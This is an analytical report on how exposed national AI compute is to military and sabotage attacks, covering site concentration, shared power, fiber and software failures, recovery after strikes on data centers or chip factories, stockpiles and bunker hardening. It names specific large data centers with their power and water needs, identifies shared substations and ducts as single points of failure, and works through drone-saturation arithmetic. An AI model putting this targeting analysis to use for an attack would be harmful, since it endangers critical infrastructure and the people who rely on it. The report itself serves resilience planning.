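The bigger problem is that the database covers only part of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that it includes 45 percent, with a 90 percent chance that the true figure is between 30 and 78 percent. Most of the sites are American. Data centers below 100 megawatts are hard to find, and together they could account for a lot of compute.

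China is much harder to assess. Globaïa's *The Build-out* (2026) shows that only three of the 86 sites Epoch AI tracked in September were Chinese. Huawei's large site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, about a twentieth of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). CSIS expects China to build much larger clusters and suggests that it could hide them at aluminium smelters, where heavy power use would look normal.

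China also has a very large number of smaller sites. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) counts 633 "hyperscale and large" data centers there in 2023, though the count isn't limited to AI data centers. China's compute may well be more scattered than America's, but there isn't enough public data to be sure.

### The survival curve

Rank a country's sites from largest to smallest, and let *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on be their shares of usable capacity. After the country loses the *k* largest, the share left is

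$$S(k) = 1 - \sum_{i=1}^{k} c_i$$

The survival curve plots *S* against *k*. An imaginary country might have five sites with 10 percent of national capacity each, ten with 3 percent each and two hundred with 0.1 percent each.

| Sites lost | Capacity left | Largest site left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10% |
| 5 | 50% | 3% |
| 15 | 20% | 0.1% |
| 115 | 10% | 0.1% |

Losing the first five sites halves the country's capacity. Losing ten more cuts it to 20 percent of the original, but halving that remainder would take another hundred losses. An attacker with a few dozen missiles could do enormous damage but would have no realistic way to destroy the remaining capacity.

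The curve assumes that the attacker knows which sites are largest and destroys every one it targets. If each strike has a 70 percent chance of success, five strikes at the largest sites destroy 35 percent of capacity on average. Five strikes at sites chosen at random from the 215 would destroy only 2.3 percent on average, even if every strike succeeded. Knowing which sites are largest therefore helps an attacker more than extra missiles would. Much of that information is public for the American sites.

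The United States is probably less concentrated than this imaginary country. The five largest sites in Epoch AI's database are all American and have 28 percent of the tracked power. If the database covers 45 percent of the world's compute, those five have about 13 percent of the world total. If the United States has three quarters of the world's compute, they have about 17 percent of the national total. Losing them would leave 83 percent, or between 71 and 89 percent given the uncertainty about coverage. This rough estimate uses power as a measure of compute, which probably understates the loss because the newest sites have the most efficient chips. It also relies on the 2025 figure for the American share.

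According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If the largest sites grow faster than total national capacity, they will hold a larger share of it.

### Shared points of failure

If several sites depend on the same substation, cable or program, an attacker can stop them all without hitting any of them. Clancy and Naugle used Epoch AI's data from early 2026 to estimate the resources that eleven of the largest sites need from outside. The water figures are for one hour at full power.

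| Site | Chips (H100 equivalents) | Power supply needed (MW) | Cooling water (litres an hour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, New Carlisle, Indiana | 472,000 | 856 | 458,000 |
| Meta, New Albany, Ohio | 476,000 | 700 | 375,000 |
| Google, New Albany, Ohio | 235,000 | 619 | 331,000 |
| Microsoft, Fayetteville, Georgia | 437,000 | 577 | 309,000 |
| Colossus 1, Memphis, Tennessee | 276,000 | 568 | 304,000 |
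| Alibaba, Zhangbei, China | 168,000 | 540 | 289,000 |
| Amazon, Canton, Mississippi | 214,000 | 389 | 208,000 |
| OpenAI, Abilene, Texas | 255,000 | 336 | 180,000 |
| Colossus 2, Memphis, Tennessee | 281,000 | 318 | 170,000 |
| Google, Pryor, Oklahoma | 63,000 | 222 | 119,000 |
| Google, Omaha, Nebraska | 110,000 | 215 | 115,000 |
| All eleven | 2,986,000 | 5,341 | 2,858,000 |

Clancy and Naugle estimate that all this equipment would need about a third of a square kilometre of floor space. Some of their numbers are out of date. Colossus 2, for example, now has more than four times the power they list. Their water figures are the weakest, because they applied one average to every site. Epoch AI identified air-cooled chillers at Abilene, which should need far less water than the table gives. Cutting the water supply would therefore stop some of these sites and barely affect others.

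Four of the eleven sites are in Memphis and New Albany, and they account for 41 percent of the power. Epoch AI also found Amazon and Microsoft data centers in the New Albany business park while looking for Meta's. It counts neighbouring sites with different owners separately, although they may well share a substation or transmission lines.

In July 2024 a faulty device on a high-voltage line in northern Virginia caused a series of brief voltage dips. About 60 data centers, drawing some 1,500 megawatts in total, disconnected from the grid almost simultaneously and switched to their own generators. Their protective equipment worked as intended, but a single fault had affected all of them. AI sites may cope less well with a long power cut, because backup generators at the largest ones increasingly fall well short of peak demand, according to Epoch AI. Texas has 15 of the sites that Epoch AI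 tracks, more than any other state. Most of Texas is on its own grid, which has few links to neighboring grids and came within minutes of complete collapse in February 2021.

Fiber routes can fail together too. A data center's operator may buy separate connections from two network companies without knowing that both run their cables through the same buried duct. If someone cuts the duct, the chips can continue running their current job, but users can't reach them and the site can't exchange updates with other sites.

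Sites thousands of kilometres apart can fail together if they share software. In June 2025 a faulty update to Google's cloud spread to all its regions within seconds and crashed the program that checks customers' requests. Services failed around the world for several hours, though the buildings were undamaged. An attacker with access to a system like this could disable far more compute than a missile could, at least briefly. This risk grows as fewer companies run more of the machines. The five largest American owners had 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*.

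Suppose three of the imaginary country's five largest sites share one substation. The ten medium sites are in two business parks, each with a single fiber route, and four cloud companies run fifty small sites each. The attacker can now stop 30 percent of capacity by disabling the substation, 15 percent by cutting the fiber route to either business park, and 5 percent through any one cloud company's software.

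| Successful attacks | Capacity left if sites fail separately | Capacity left with shared parts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 70% |
| 3 | 70% | 40% |
| 5 | 50% | 20% |
| 7 | 44% | 10% |
| 9 | 38% | 0% |

Halving the last 20 percent now takes two successful attacks instead of a hundred. The loss may not last as long, because a company can often reverse a bad software update within hours but would need much longer to replace a destroyed building. The zero in the last row may therefore describe an outage of only a few hours.

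A little dependence between sites is enough to remove most of the safety in numbers. Suppose each of *n* equal sites has a chance *p* of being out of action, and the correlation between any two is *ρ*, which is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. The average share out of action is *p* in every case, but the standard deviation, which measures how far the result typically strays from that average, is

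$$\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)}$$

If each of two hundred sites has a 10 percent chance of failing, and the failures are independent, the standard deviation of the share of sites lost is about 2 percentage points. A correlation of only 0.1 between failures raises it to almost 10, so losing a quarter or more of the sites at once becomes a realistic possibility. As with copies of a model's weights, giving half of the sites separate power or different software would help more than adding sites.

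### What the remaining sites could do

Inference can continue on scattered sites without much difficulty. Epoch AI's ownership figures imply that the world had AI compute equivalent to about 20 million H100s at the end of 2025, so the American share was perhaps 15 million. A site with 0.1 percent of that share would have the equivalent of 15,000 H100s and could run more than 900 copies of a trillion-weight model, even at 16 chips per copy. Distance from users is a minor problem, since a signal takes about 30 milliseconds to travel 3,000 kilometres through fiber and back.

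Inference sites also have spare capacity. If their chips normally run at 40 percent of capacity, as Clancy and Naugle assume, it is mainly because demand varies during the day. A country that lost half of these chips could in principle do the same work by running the rest at 80 percent. Users would have to wait, perhaps until night for a long programming task, and running the remaining chips harder would do little for services that need an immediate answer.

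Large training runs depend on the size of the largest surviving site as well as on total remaining compute. Suppose a run needs 90 days at one of the imaginary country's 10 percent sites. After five losses, the largest remaining sites have 3 percent each, and four of them together could finish the run in about 75 days. Google DeepMind's experiments with eight separate groups of chips suggest that this might work, if the developer had prepared the software and network links beforehand. After fifteen losses, one of the remaining small sites would need 25 years, and matching the original site would take a hundred of them, far more than anyone has shown to work for frontier training.

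The country could therefore lose the ability to train a frontier model while a fifth of its capacity still worked. CSIS goes further and argues that national totals don't matter, only whether a country can concentrate enough compute for at least one laboratory to compete. This is a good argument about training the next frontier model, but it is little help in estimating how many hospitals, companies and army units could keep using the models they already have.

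Much research would also survive. Epoch AI previously found that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. Many experiments need only a small cluster, so researchers could keep testing ideas at scattered sites even if they had nowhere to train a full-size model.

### Redirecting what survives

After an attack, the government has to decide who gets the surviving compute. Suppose essential users, such as the armed forces, hospitals and grid operators, needed 5 percent of the country's capacity before the attack, and 20 percent of that capacity survives. If every user takes the same cut, the essential ones receive only a fifth of what they need. If they get priority, they receive everything they need, and three quarters of the surviving compute is left for everyone else.

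Surviving data centers would have plenty of less urgent work to interrupt. Epoch AI estimates that five leading AI developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, used the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s at the end of 2025, roughly 30 percent of the world total. Much of the rest was used to select advertisements, rank posts or serve other cloud customers. Cloud companies already have a way to interrupt some of this work, because they rent out machines at a discount on the condition that they can take them back at a few minutes' notice. They could stop those jobs first, then pause training runs after saving a checkpoint, and then limit consumer use. But essential users would also need their models, data and security approvals in place at the surviving sites. A ministry that had only used one secure data center could have a legal right to thousands of GPUs elsewhere and be unable to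 put secret documents on them.

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that the Department of Defense seek agreements with cloud providers and other operators that would "codify priority access to computing resources in the event of a national emergency". The plan set no deadline and didn't specify how much compute the department would need or which customers would lose theirs. It is unclear whether any provider has since signed such an agreement.

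The government could also compel companies to provide computing capacity. The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, has long let presidents require companies to accept defence orders and fill them before others. Its powers cover services as well as goods, so they could plausibly extend to cloud computing, but the main ones expire unless Congress renews them. Even with the law in force, an advance agreement would have an advantage, because the provider could rehearse the switch.

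Emergency powers can also take compute offline. A 2025 Texas law requires very large new electricity users to be able to cut their demand when the grid is close to failing. This makes sense if the alternative is blackouts in homes and hospitals. But if the grid operator doesn't know which data centers are running essential services, it could switch off the ones that the Department of Defense had just claimed.

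China has gone further in pooling its compute. Its National Unified Computing Power Network, launched in 2022, is meant to share computing across the country much as a grid shares electricity. CSIS reports a plan to put 60 percent of the network's computing power in designated hub areas. The network could make it easier to move essential work away from damaged sites, but it could also add shared points of failure, especially if many sites in one hub depend on the same power lines or one system assigns work to all of them.

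## How fast lost capacity can be replaced

The stock of AI chips is growing so fast that most of the compute a country will have in two years hasn't been made yet. Destroying today's data centers doesn't reduce that future supply. After the first few months, a country's recovery therefore depends more on how much new compute still arrives than on how much it lost.

### The arithmetic of growth

Set a country's capacity on the day of the attack at 1, and let *D* be the number of months in which it normally doubles. Without the attack, capacity after *t* months would be 2^(*t*/*D*). The attack destroys a share *f* of what exists, and afterwards a share *g* of the planned new supply arrives. Capacity is then

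$$C(t) = (1-f) + g\left(2^{t/D} - 1\right)$$

The first term is what survived and the second is what has been added since.

With a doubling time of ten months, 90 percent destroyed and all the planned supply arriving (*g* = 1), this becomes 2^(*t*/10) − 0.9. The country is back at its old level when 2^(*t*/10) = 1.9, which takes 10 × log₂ 1.9, or about 9.3 months. After 20 months it has 3.1 units instead of the planned 4. Without the attack it would have reached 3.1 after 16.3 months, so it is 3.7 months behind. The gap stays at 0.9 units, but it becomes a smaller share of planned capacity as the total grows.

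If new supply instead shrinks in proportion to what survived, perhaps because investors lose confidence, *g* is 0.1 and the formula reduces to 0.1 × 2^(*t*/10). The country stays at a tenth of its planned capacity, about 33 months (10 × log₂ 10) behind, for as long as the shortfall lasts.

In the long run, the surviving chips become a negligible part of the total, and the country's lag approaches *D* × log₂(1/*g*). A country that receives half of its planned supply ends up one doubling time behind, whether the attack destroyed 20 or 90 percent of its compute.

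Ten months is close to the doubling time in AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, which has the world's stock growing 2.25 times a year. More recent measurements show slightly faster growth. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had doubled every nine months since 2024, or grown about 2.5 times a year. If sales keep growing at that rate, the total stock will eventually do the same. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, which means it doubled every 7.6 months. There is some evidence that growth has slowed further, but Epoch AI warns that the slowdown isn't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before NVIDIA's next generation of chips.

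The table shows the effect of losing 90 percent at several rates of growth. All figures are in months.

| Doubling time | Old level returns after | Lag after 20 months, full supply | Lag if supply falls to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.6 | 7.0 | 1.7 | 25 |
| 9 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 30 |
| 10 | 9.3 | 3.7 | 33 |
| 18 | 16.7 | 14.0 | 60 |

Nine months seems to be the best current figure, but it is for the whole world, and a single country's capacity may grow faster or slower. The last row shows that if the boom faded, a country would need well over a year to regain its old level, even if every planned chip arrived.

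Inference capacity might recover sooner than the total stock of chips. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while compute grew 2.6 times. At that pace, a country would regain its old capacity to run agents in about five months.

### Data centers or factories

An attack on data centers raises *f*, while an attack on chip factories lowers *g*. The next table compares three cases, assuming a doubling time of nine months. The attacker destroys 90 percent of the country's compute in the first case, 90 percent of its future supply in the second, and 90 percent of both in the third. Each figure is the country's capacity as a share of what it had planned for that date.

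| Months after the attack | Data centers hit | Factories hit | Both hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| 3 | 29% | 81% | 10% |
| 9 | 55% | 55% | 10% |
| 18 | 78% | 33% | 10% |
| 36 | 94% | 16% | 10% |

Losing the data centers does more harm than losing the factories for the first nine months, and less after that. The column for factories somewhat overstates the harm, because finished chips in warehouses would keep arriving for a while and some production might resume within three years.

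If a project needs the capacity planned for three years from now, 94 percent of that capacity has yet to be made, and an attack on the factories could prevent most of it from being made. The share still to be made is 60 percent for a project a year from its goal and 21 percent for one three months away.

### A model of strikes on AI compute

A quantitative model published in 2026 simulates strikes on American and Chinese compute and estimates how long the strikes would delay superintelligence. It measures progress in effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If researchers learn to train an equally good AI model with half the calculations, the same chips provide twice as much effective compute.

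The modeller took the growth of the chip stock from the *AI 2027* forecast and used Epoch AI's data for a rough picture of how each country's chips are spread over its sites. That data covers little of China, so China's share came from other estimates. It starts at about 14 percent of the world total and falls to 9 percent by the time of the strike, because the modeller assumed that the United States will have cut off some of China's chip imports, smuggling and rented computing. A forecast of software progress then estimates how much the compute improves algorithms, since more chips allow more experiments and more AI systems working as researchers. The simulation removes some of a country's compute and compares when the country reaches its target with when it would have done so otherwise.

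The minimal strikes hit either the largest data centers or the supply chain. Destroying between 50 and 90 percent of a country's existing compute hardly changes the date, because new chips soon outnumber the lost ones. Hitting the supply chain causes a peak delay almost ten times as long. Only a handful of factories make the most advanced chips or do the advanced packaging that joins them to their memory. The modeller thinks destroying these factories would probably remove more than 90 percent of new compute for years. Even an attack limited to TSMC in Taiwan and SMIC in China would delay the whole supply.

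But such an attack has to come early, when leaders have the least evidence to justify it. By the time a government has seen models powerful enough to convince it that the danger is real, most of the chips a rival needs are already installed.

Medium strikes combine the two. They add little to the peak delay, but their effect lasts longer, because a country that has lost its installed chips depends more on the factories. In the maximal version, the attacker destroys 90 percent of existing compute and then 90 percent of whatever comes online each month. If the factories can make only a tenth of the planned chips and a tenth of those survive, about 1 percent of the planned supply remains.

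In these scenarios, attacks in the last year of development delayed superintelligence by at most three years. Overall, the modeller estimates a delay of one to five years and concludes that strikes on compute alone can't keep a determined state from superintelligence for good. This supports the doubts of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that works on the dangers of superintelligence. Its *Refining MAIM* questioned whether sabotage could deny a rival progress and therefore whether the threat would deter anyone.

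The attacker would also have to hit several dozen places, many with more than one building or power connection to destroy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that both leading countries have nuclear weapons and that eliminating a rival's programme might not be feasible anyway.

Such an attack would be harder for China than for the United States, because China would have more sites to destroy and fewer forces able to reach them. China also relies on imported and smuggled chips from the same supply chain, and an American counterstrike could then leave it further behind than before.

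#### Giving the surviving chips to one project

The victim can recover much of the loss by concentrating its remaining compute in one company. In the simulation, the government gives the leading AI company 90 percent of the surviving compute and of everything built later, and the company uses all of it for research and development. This almost offsets the loss from a medium strike. After an attack on the supply chain alone, the leading project can end up with more compute than it would have had in peacetime. If a Chinese blockade of Taiwan intended to slow the American project frightened Washington into taking over the industry, it might therefore speed the project up.

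The effect is so large because the leading project receives most of the surviving compute, and the leading company had been spending much of its own on customers. If 10 percent of national compute survives and the project receives nine tenths of it, the project has 9 percent of the old national total. In the simulation, the leading company initially spends 37 percent of its compute on customers. At that rate, a company that held 14 percent of national compute before the attack would have used about 9 percent of the national total for research, so its research compute would not fall.

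That is close to the present situation. At the end of 2025, the five leading developers that Epoch AI tracks each used, on average, compute equal to about 8 percent of the rough American total. But according to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the industry as a whole. If one company already held 40 percent of national compute, the same policy would leave it with less than a quarter of what it had.

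The offset also depends on using the surviving chips together, which is hard if only small sites are left. The government would need time to take control of the chips, and engineers would need time to move their software, so centralisation would probably help less in the first months than the simulation suggests.

### How far to trust the three-year limit

The modeller assumes that the victim keeps building at the planned pace, but concedes that an attack would frighten off investors and insurers. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts this year's spending on computing clusters by the biggest American technology companies at about $670 billion, or 2 percent of the country's GDP. If private investors withdrew half of that and nobody replaced it, the country would end up about nine months behind its old path, or 18 months behind if they withdrew three quarters.

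A government could afford to pay for replacement. At the height of the Second World War, the United States spent well over a third of its GDP on defence. In the Gulf, most AI projects went ahead after the strikes on Amazon, but those strikes damaged only a few sites and weren't an attempt to destroy the region's AI industry. Continued investment is plausible after a limited strike, but during a sustained campaign it would depend on whether the government could protect what it was paying for.

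The forecast of better algorithms matters even more. The next table shows a simplified calculation, separate from the strike model, in which an attack cuts a country's compute to a tenth one year before the country would have reached its target. Algorithms improve by a fixed factor each year. After the attack, compute either grows by a factor of 2.5 each year or stays at a tenth because the attacker destroys everything the country adds.

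| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Delay if compute grows again | Delay if compute stays at a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 1.7 years | 7.9 years |
| 3 times | 1.1 years | 2.9 years |
| 10 times | 0.7 years | 1.4 years |

A three-year limit is thus reasonable if algorithms improve quickly, but far too low if they don't. The attack itself could slow algorithmic progress, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. The strike model allows for this, but it also includes an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up the research that improves them. The finding that states can't deny superintelligence for long depends on that forecast, which is much less certain than the growth of chip supply.

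A three-year delay is too short for a state that hopes to prevent superintelligence permanently, but it might be enough for a state that is one year behind its rival and can escape retaliation. Saved files also affect who benefits from the delay. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* considers an agreement under which other countries would destroy the data centers of a state that broke the rules. If that state moved its weights and research results out just before the attack, it would have a decisive head start in the race to rebuild.

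How long an attack delays superintelligence is a poor measure of the harm to people who use compute for other things. If compute doubles every nine months and all planned supply still arrives, a country that loses 90 percent of its compute is less than three months behind its original schedule 20 months later. But it loses 55 percent of the computing it had planned for the first year, and hospitals and companies can't make up for that by having plenty of chips two years later.

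Centralising compute would leave essential users with even less. In the strike model, the leading project can take over compute used for customer inference, because answering customers' questions doesn't advance AI research. If a tenth of compute survives and one project receives 90 percent of it, all other users share 1 percent of the old capacity. Essential users who needed 5 percent before the attack would get at most a fifth of that at first. Even if they took all the compute that didn't go to the project, they would wait more than four months for enough new chips to meet their needs. A government that had to keep its army and hospitals running could not centralise compute as thoroughly as in the simulation.

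### How long each part takes

The formula treats new supply as a single flow, but a data center needs many parts and can't open until the slowest one is ready. The table gives rough peacetime waits, based mainly on conditions in the United States and Taiwan in 2025.

| Input | Typical wait |
|---|---|
| AI chips, from the start of manufacture to a finished server | about 6 months |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 6 months to make, but often sold out a year ahead |
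| New factory for advanced chips | 2 to 4 years |
| Large power transformer | 2 to 3 years |
| Large gas turbine | 3 to 7 years |
| Grid connection for a very large site | 2 to 7 years |
| Data center building | 1 to 2 years |

AI chips and high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside a chip and feeds it data, take only months to make. But the factories are usually full, so a new customer has to wait for another customer's production slot to open up.

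A determined builder can beat some of these figures. Musk's company xAI installed the first 100,000 GPUs at Colossus 1 in about four months in 2024, by using an existing factory building and bringing in mobile gas turbines. Large transformers, which a few specialised plants build to order, are much harder to get quickly.

Power is often the slowest part even in peacetime. *The Compute Coalition* (Carnegie Endowment, 2026) reports from its financial model of data centers that the time it takes to get a site running matters more than energy costs or tax incentives.

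#### After an attack on data centers

If the chip factories are intact, planned chips still go to planned sites and growth continues. How hard it is to replace the lost chips as well depends on how much compute the country had. If 90 percent of the United States' stock were destroyed, the world's factories would take almost seven months at current growth to make that much compute again. A country with 2 percent of the world's compute could replace the same share of its stock with a week of the world's production. Its main difficulty would be finding buildings with power and persuading suppliers to serve it first.

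Suppliers can quickly deliver large numbers of chips to a favoured customer. Broadcom, which helps make Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, about 65 percent more than in the previous quarter, according to Epoch AI. The newer chips were also more powerful, so the total computing power shipped doubled. Broadcom had presumably reserved the factory capacity long before, so this is weak evidence that anyone could arrange a similar increase after an attack.

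The main bottleneck in restoring a damaged site depends on what the attacker hit. If the chips burned but the substation still works, the owner keeps its grid connection and needs chips and a building. If the transformers were destroyed but most of the chips survived, as they may have at Amazon's worst-hit site in the Emirates, electrical equipment could delay the repair longer than anything else. Moving the chips to another building with spare power would be quicker.

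#### After an attack on factories

If the chip factories were destroyed, chips would replace electricity as the scarce input. Power companies and builders would keep finishing sites, but there would be no chips to put in them. Recovery would then depend on how soon someone could make advanced chips again. TSMC's first factory in Arizona took more than three years to go from the start of construction to volume production, even with help from the company's main plants in Taiwan. After an attack on Taiwan, a new factory might have to do without that help and compete for the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of these machines and ships only a few dozen a year.

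Some production would continue elsewhere. TSMC already makes advanced chips in Arizona, and Samsung and Intel have their own factories. But a chip designed for one company's process has to be redesigned for another's, which can take a year or more. Losing only the packaging plants would be less serious, because they are easier to build than chip factories. Losing the memory factories, most of which are in South Korea, could stop the supply of AI chips even if every TSMC plant were untouched.

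### Stockpiles

Chips are awkward to store because they become outdated quickly. *AI 2027* projects that chip efficiency will improve 1.35 times a year. At that rate, a chip stored for three years would do about 40 percent of the work of a new one. NVIDIA's Blackwell generation has already replaced the H100 and H200, the standard AI chips of a few years ago. The B300, a Blackwell chip, accounts for most of the AI computing power that NVIDIA sells, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*.

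The reserve also shrinks relative to the country's total capacity. If a country sets aside chips equal to 10 percent of its capacity and capacity grows 2.5 times a year, the reserve equals 4 percent of capacity after one year and 1.6 percent after two. The government would have to keep buying chips to maintain the reserve's share. Buyers spend tens of billions of dollars on AI chips every quarter, so even a reserve equal to one month of those purchases would probably cost more than $10 billion, and the chips would sit idle until an attack.

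A fresh reserve would still be valuable in the first weeks. If an attack destroyed 90 percent of capacity, a 10 percent reserve would double what was left, provided the country had somewhere to install and power it. But capacity would return to its old level only about three weeks sooner. The reserve would be useful for longer after an attack on factories, because little other hardware would be arriving.

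Retired chips would make a cheaper reserve. A government could buy them from cloud companies as they upgrade and store them away from the main sites. Old chips use more electricity for the same work, which is a serious drawback if the attacker has hit the power supply. It would matter much less after an attack on chip factories, when there would be more power than the available chips could use.

Electrical equipment is far better suited to storage. A large transformer can last for decades. Each one costs several million dollars, so the spares for a gigawatt site might cost around $100 million, compared with tens of billions for its chips. Having them ready could save two years of waiting. Transformers have to match the site's voltage, and the largest weigh hundreds of tonnes, so owners should agree on a few standard designs and plan the transport in advance. They should also store the spares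 well away from the substations where they would be used.

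## Hardening, dispersal and rebuilding compared for each goal

Spare electrical transformers, bunkers and extra sites all come out of the same budget. The best mix depends on what the owner most wants to keep, because each protects some things well and others badly.

| | Hardening | Dispersal | Rebuilding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Cheap, since a vault and one server fit in a small bunker | Cheapest against bombs, but each unencrypted copy adds a risk of theft | Means training again, which takes months and gives a different model |
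| Training run | Has to cover the whole cluster with its power and cooling | Easy for checkpoints, hard for the computation itself | Works if a checkpoint survives and a large cluster is available soon |
| National capacity | Affordable for a small essential share | Limits the loss from each strike, unless the sites share parts | Replaces most of the loss in time, but not in the first months or under continued attack |

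### Hardening

A drive holding model weights in a vault needs neither power nor cooling, and the single server that can run a trillion-weight model would fit in almost any bunker with a diesel generator. Some companies already run whole data centers underground. The Swedish company Bahnhof operates one in a civil defence bunker from 1943, according to the industry newsletter Data Center Richness. *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026) quotes prices from Larry Hall, whose Kansas firm Survival Condo sells bunker space. The cheapest site his firm had priced was an existing bunker for $45 million, and its 54,000 square feet are far more than one server needs.

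A bunker doesn't keep out a network intruder or an employee with a pass. A strike could also block its entrance or cut its data link, leaving the weights intact but out of reach for weeks. The owner should therefore keep at least one other copy elsewhere.

#### Burying a training cluster

A training run is much harder to shelter, because the cluster has to keep working. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that nobody can currently defend data centers above ground against hypersonic missiles, and that burying them would be a poor answer. They say construction would take three to five times as long and push total spending to several hundred billion dollars. Cooling would be difficult, and adding ten times as many chips later would be close to impossible. Saboteurs could strike during construction, and hackers and insiders would remain a threat afterwards. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks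 and Khoja, 2025) adds that frontier data centers are too large and give off too much heat to bury easily, and that a developer that stopped to protect itself against every kind of sabotage would fall behind its competitors.

Neither work breaks down the cost, but bunker prices suggest that concrete is the smaller part of it. Hall told Jones that nuclear-hardened space underground costs more than $2,000 per square foot in the United States, twice as much as building above ground. Clancy and Naugle's estimate of floor space implies about 670,000 square feet of equipment per gigawatt. At Hall's prices, sheltering it would cost about $1.3 billion, or $0.7 billion more than an ordinary building. If the cluster needed five times that space, the extra cost would be about $3.4 billion, compared with the $30 billion price that Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources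 say* gives for the one-gigawatt Stargate site in the Emirates. This calculation is rough because Hall sells bunkers, most of his clients want small ones, and his prices exclude power, cooling and servers.

Time is a more serious objection. Hall expects an underground site to take more than three years to build, compared with one and a half to three years above ground. Applied to the same above-ground range, Hendrycks and colleagues' multiple would give four and a half to 15 years. The owner can wait until the end to buy the chips but has to fix the size of the tunnels, power lines and cooling at the start. Computing power at the largest single site has been doubling every seven months, much faster than chip efficiency has improved. A shelter designed for today's largest cluster would therefore be too small for a frontier run if it opened several years later.

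The other serious objection to burying a cluster is heat. A gigawatt cluster turns nearly all its electricity into heat, which has to leave through pipes to cooling equipment on the surface. An attacker who can't reach the chips can still stop the run by destroying that equipment or the power lines. Burying a cluster may therefore do more to shorten an interruption than to prevent one, because replacing chillers and cables should be much quicker than replacing the chips as well.

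*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could hide a cluster equivalent to 100,000 H100s on the seabed. Undersea cables could easily carry the 150 to 200 megawatts it would need, and seawater would cool the chips. Maintenance is the severe problem, because technicians on a large training run constantly have to reseat connectors, clean optical fibres and swap failed links. A sealed site would instead need a great many spare connections, and training would take longer. It would also be open to other attacks. Loudspeakers tuned to about 5 kilohertz can disrupt hard drives underwater within minutes, and saboteurs can reach the seabed, as they did in the 2022 explosions that wrecked the Nord Stream gas pipelines.

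Sealed sites look more promising for inference. Microsoft's Project Natick kept 864 servers on the seabed off Orkney for two years, and fewer than 1 percent failed, about an eighth of the rate on land. Natick drew only 240 kilowatts and had no GPUs. The same power would supply about 17 servers with eight modern GPUs each. If one server failed, the others could keep handling queries.

#### What the Emirates are planning

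The Emirates are considering burying some of their data centers anyway. According to Reuters, which spoke to six people familiar with the plans, the five-gigawatt campus near Abu Dhabi will probably become a network of sites across the country, some of them underground. Officials are also considering sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data, such as military data. Other likely measures include blast-resistant concrete and backup power and cooling. Reuters couldn't determine how close the plan is to completion or how it would affect costs and timing. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was "progressing as planned" and that details were under continuous review. Six weeks later, The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) described everything beyond the first gigawatt as still only planned.

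The reported plan is weaker evidence against Hendrycks and Khoja than it first appears. The first phase, a one-gigawatt cluster, is going ahead at its current site, with some protection against air attack. Most of the rest would be spread out, and only the most sensitive data would be stored inside mountains. Nobody has reported a plan to bury a whole frontier cluster.

Political objections may matter as much as the engineering ones. Hendrycks and colleagues want rival states to agree formally not to fortify large data centers, because even a rumour of such work could convince one state that another had begun a bid for dominance. A vault for a few servers is unlikely to cause that reaction.

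#### Sheltering part of a country's capacity

Shelters could protect a share of national capacity. If essential users need 5 percent of American compute, they need the equivalent of roughly 750,000 H100s. With the same power use per H100-equivalent as the largest American sites, these chips would draw about 0.7 gigawatts and fill 35 bunkers of 20 megawatts each. This programme would be large but conceivable, especially because inference doesn't need all the chips in one place. The secure inference sites that RAND has proposed against theft and tampering would also be good candidates for bomb protection.

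#### Guards, air defence and on-site power

Cheaper measures can protect the sites that stay above ground. Forbes' *AI Data Centers Are Now A Big Geopolitical Risk* reports that advanced security adds up to 5 percent to construction costs. Land, power and buildings cost about $12 million per megawatt, so security for a gigawatt site would cost up to $600 million. Fences, gatehouses and vehicle barriers cost $5 million to $20 million even at smaller sites, and anti-drone systems cost between a few hundred thousand and a few million dollars. Arab News' *Emerging risks in the digital infrastructure push* estimates that hardening, anti-drone systems and redundant power will raise the capital costs of new projects in the Gulf by 15 to 20 percent, but it doesn't explain the basis for that figure.

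These measures are meant to protect against truck bombs, intruders and small drones, and would do little against a ballistic missile. They might have helped a good deal at Amazon's worst-hit site, where water and damage to the building seem to have stopped far more computers than the explosion did.

Air defence has to stop nearly everything. If defenders shoot down each incoming drone with probability *d*, the chance that at least one of *k* drones gets through is 1 − *d*ᵏ. With *d* at 90 percent and 20 drones, that chance is 88 percent. Raising *d* to 99 percent cuts it to 18 percent, but sending 100 drones raises it to 63 percent. Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) quotes a warning that a $5,000 drone could take out a $20 billion facility. At that price, 20 drones would cost $100,000. A single drone won't always disable a site, though very few were enough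 to do so in the Gulf.

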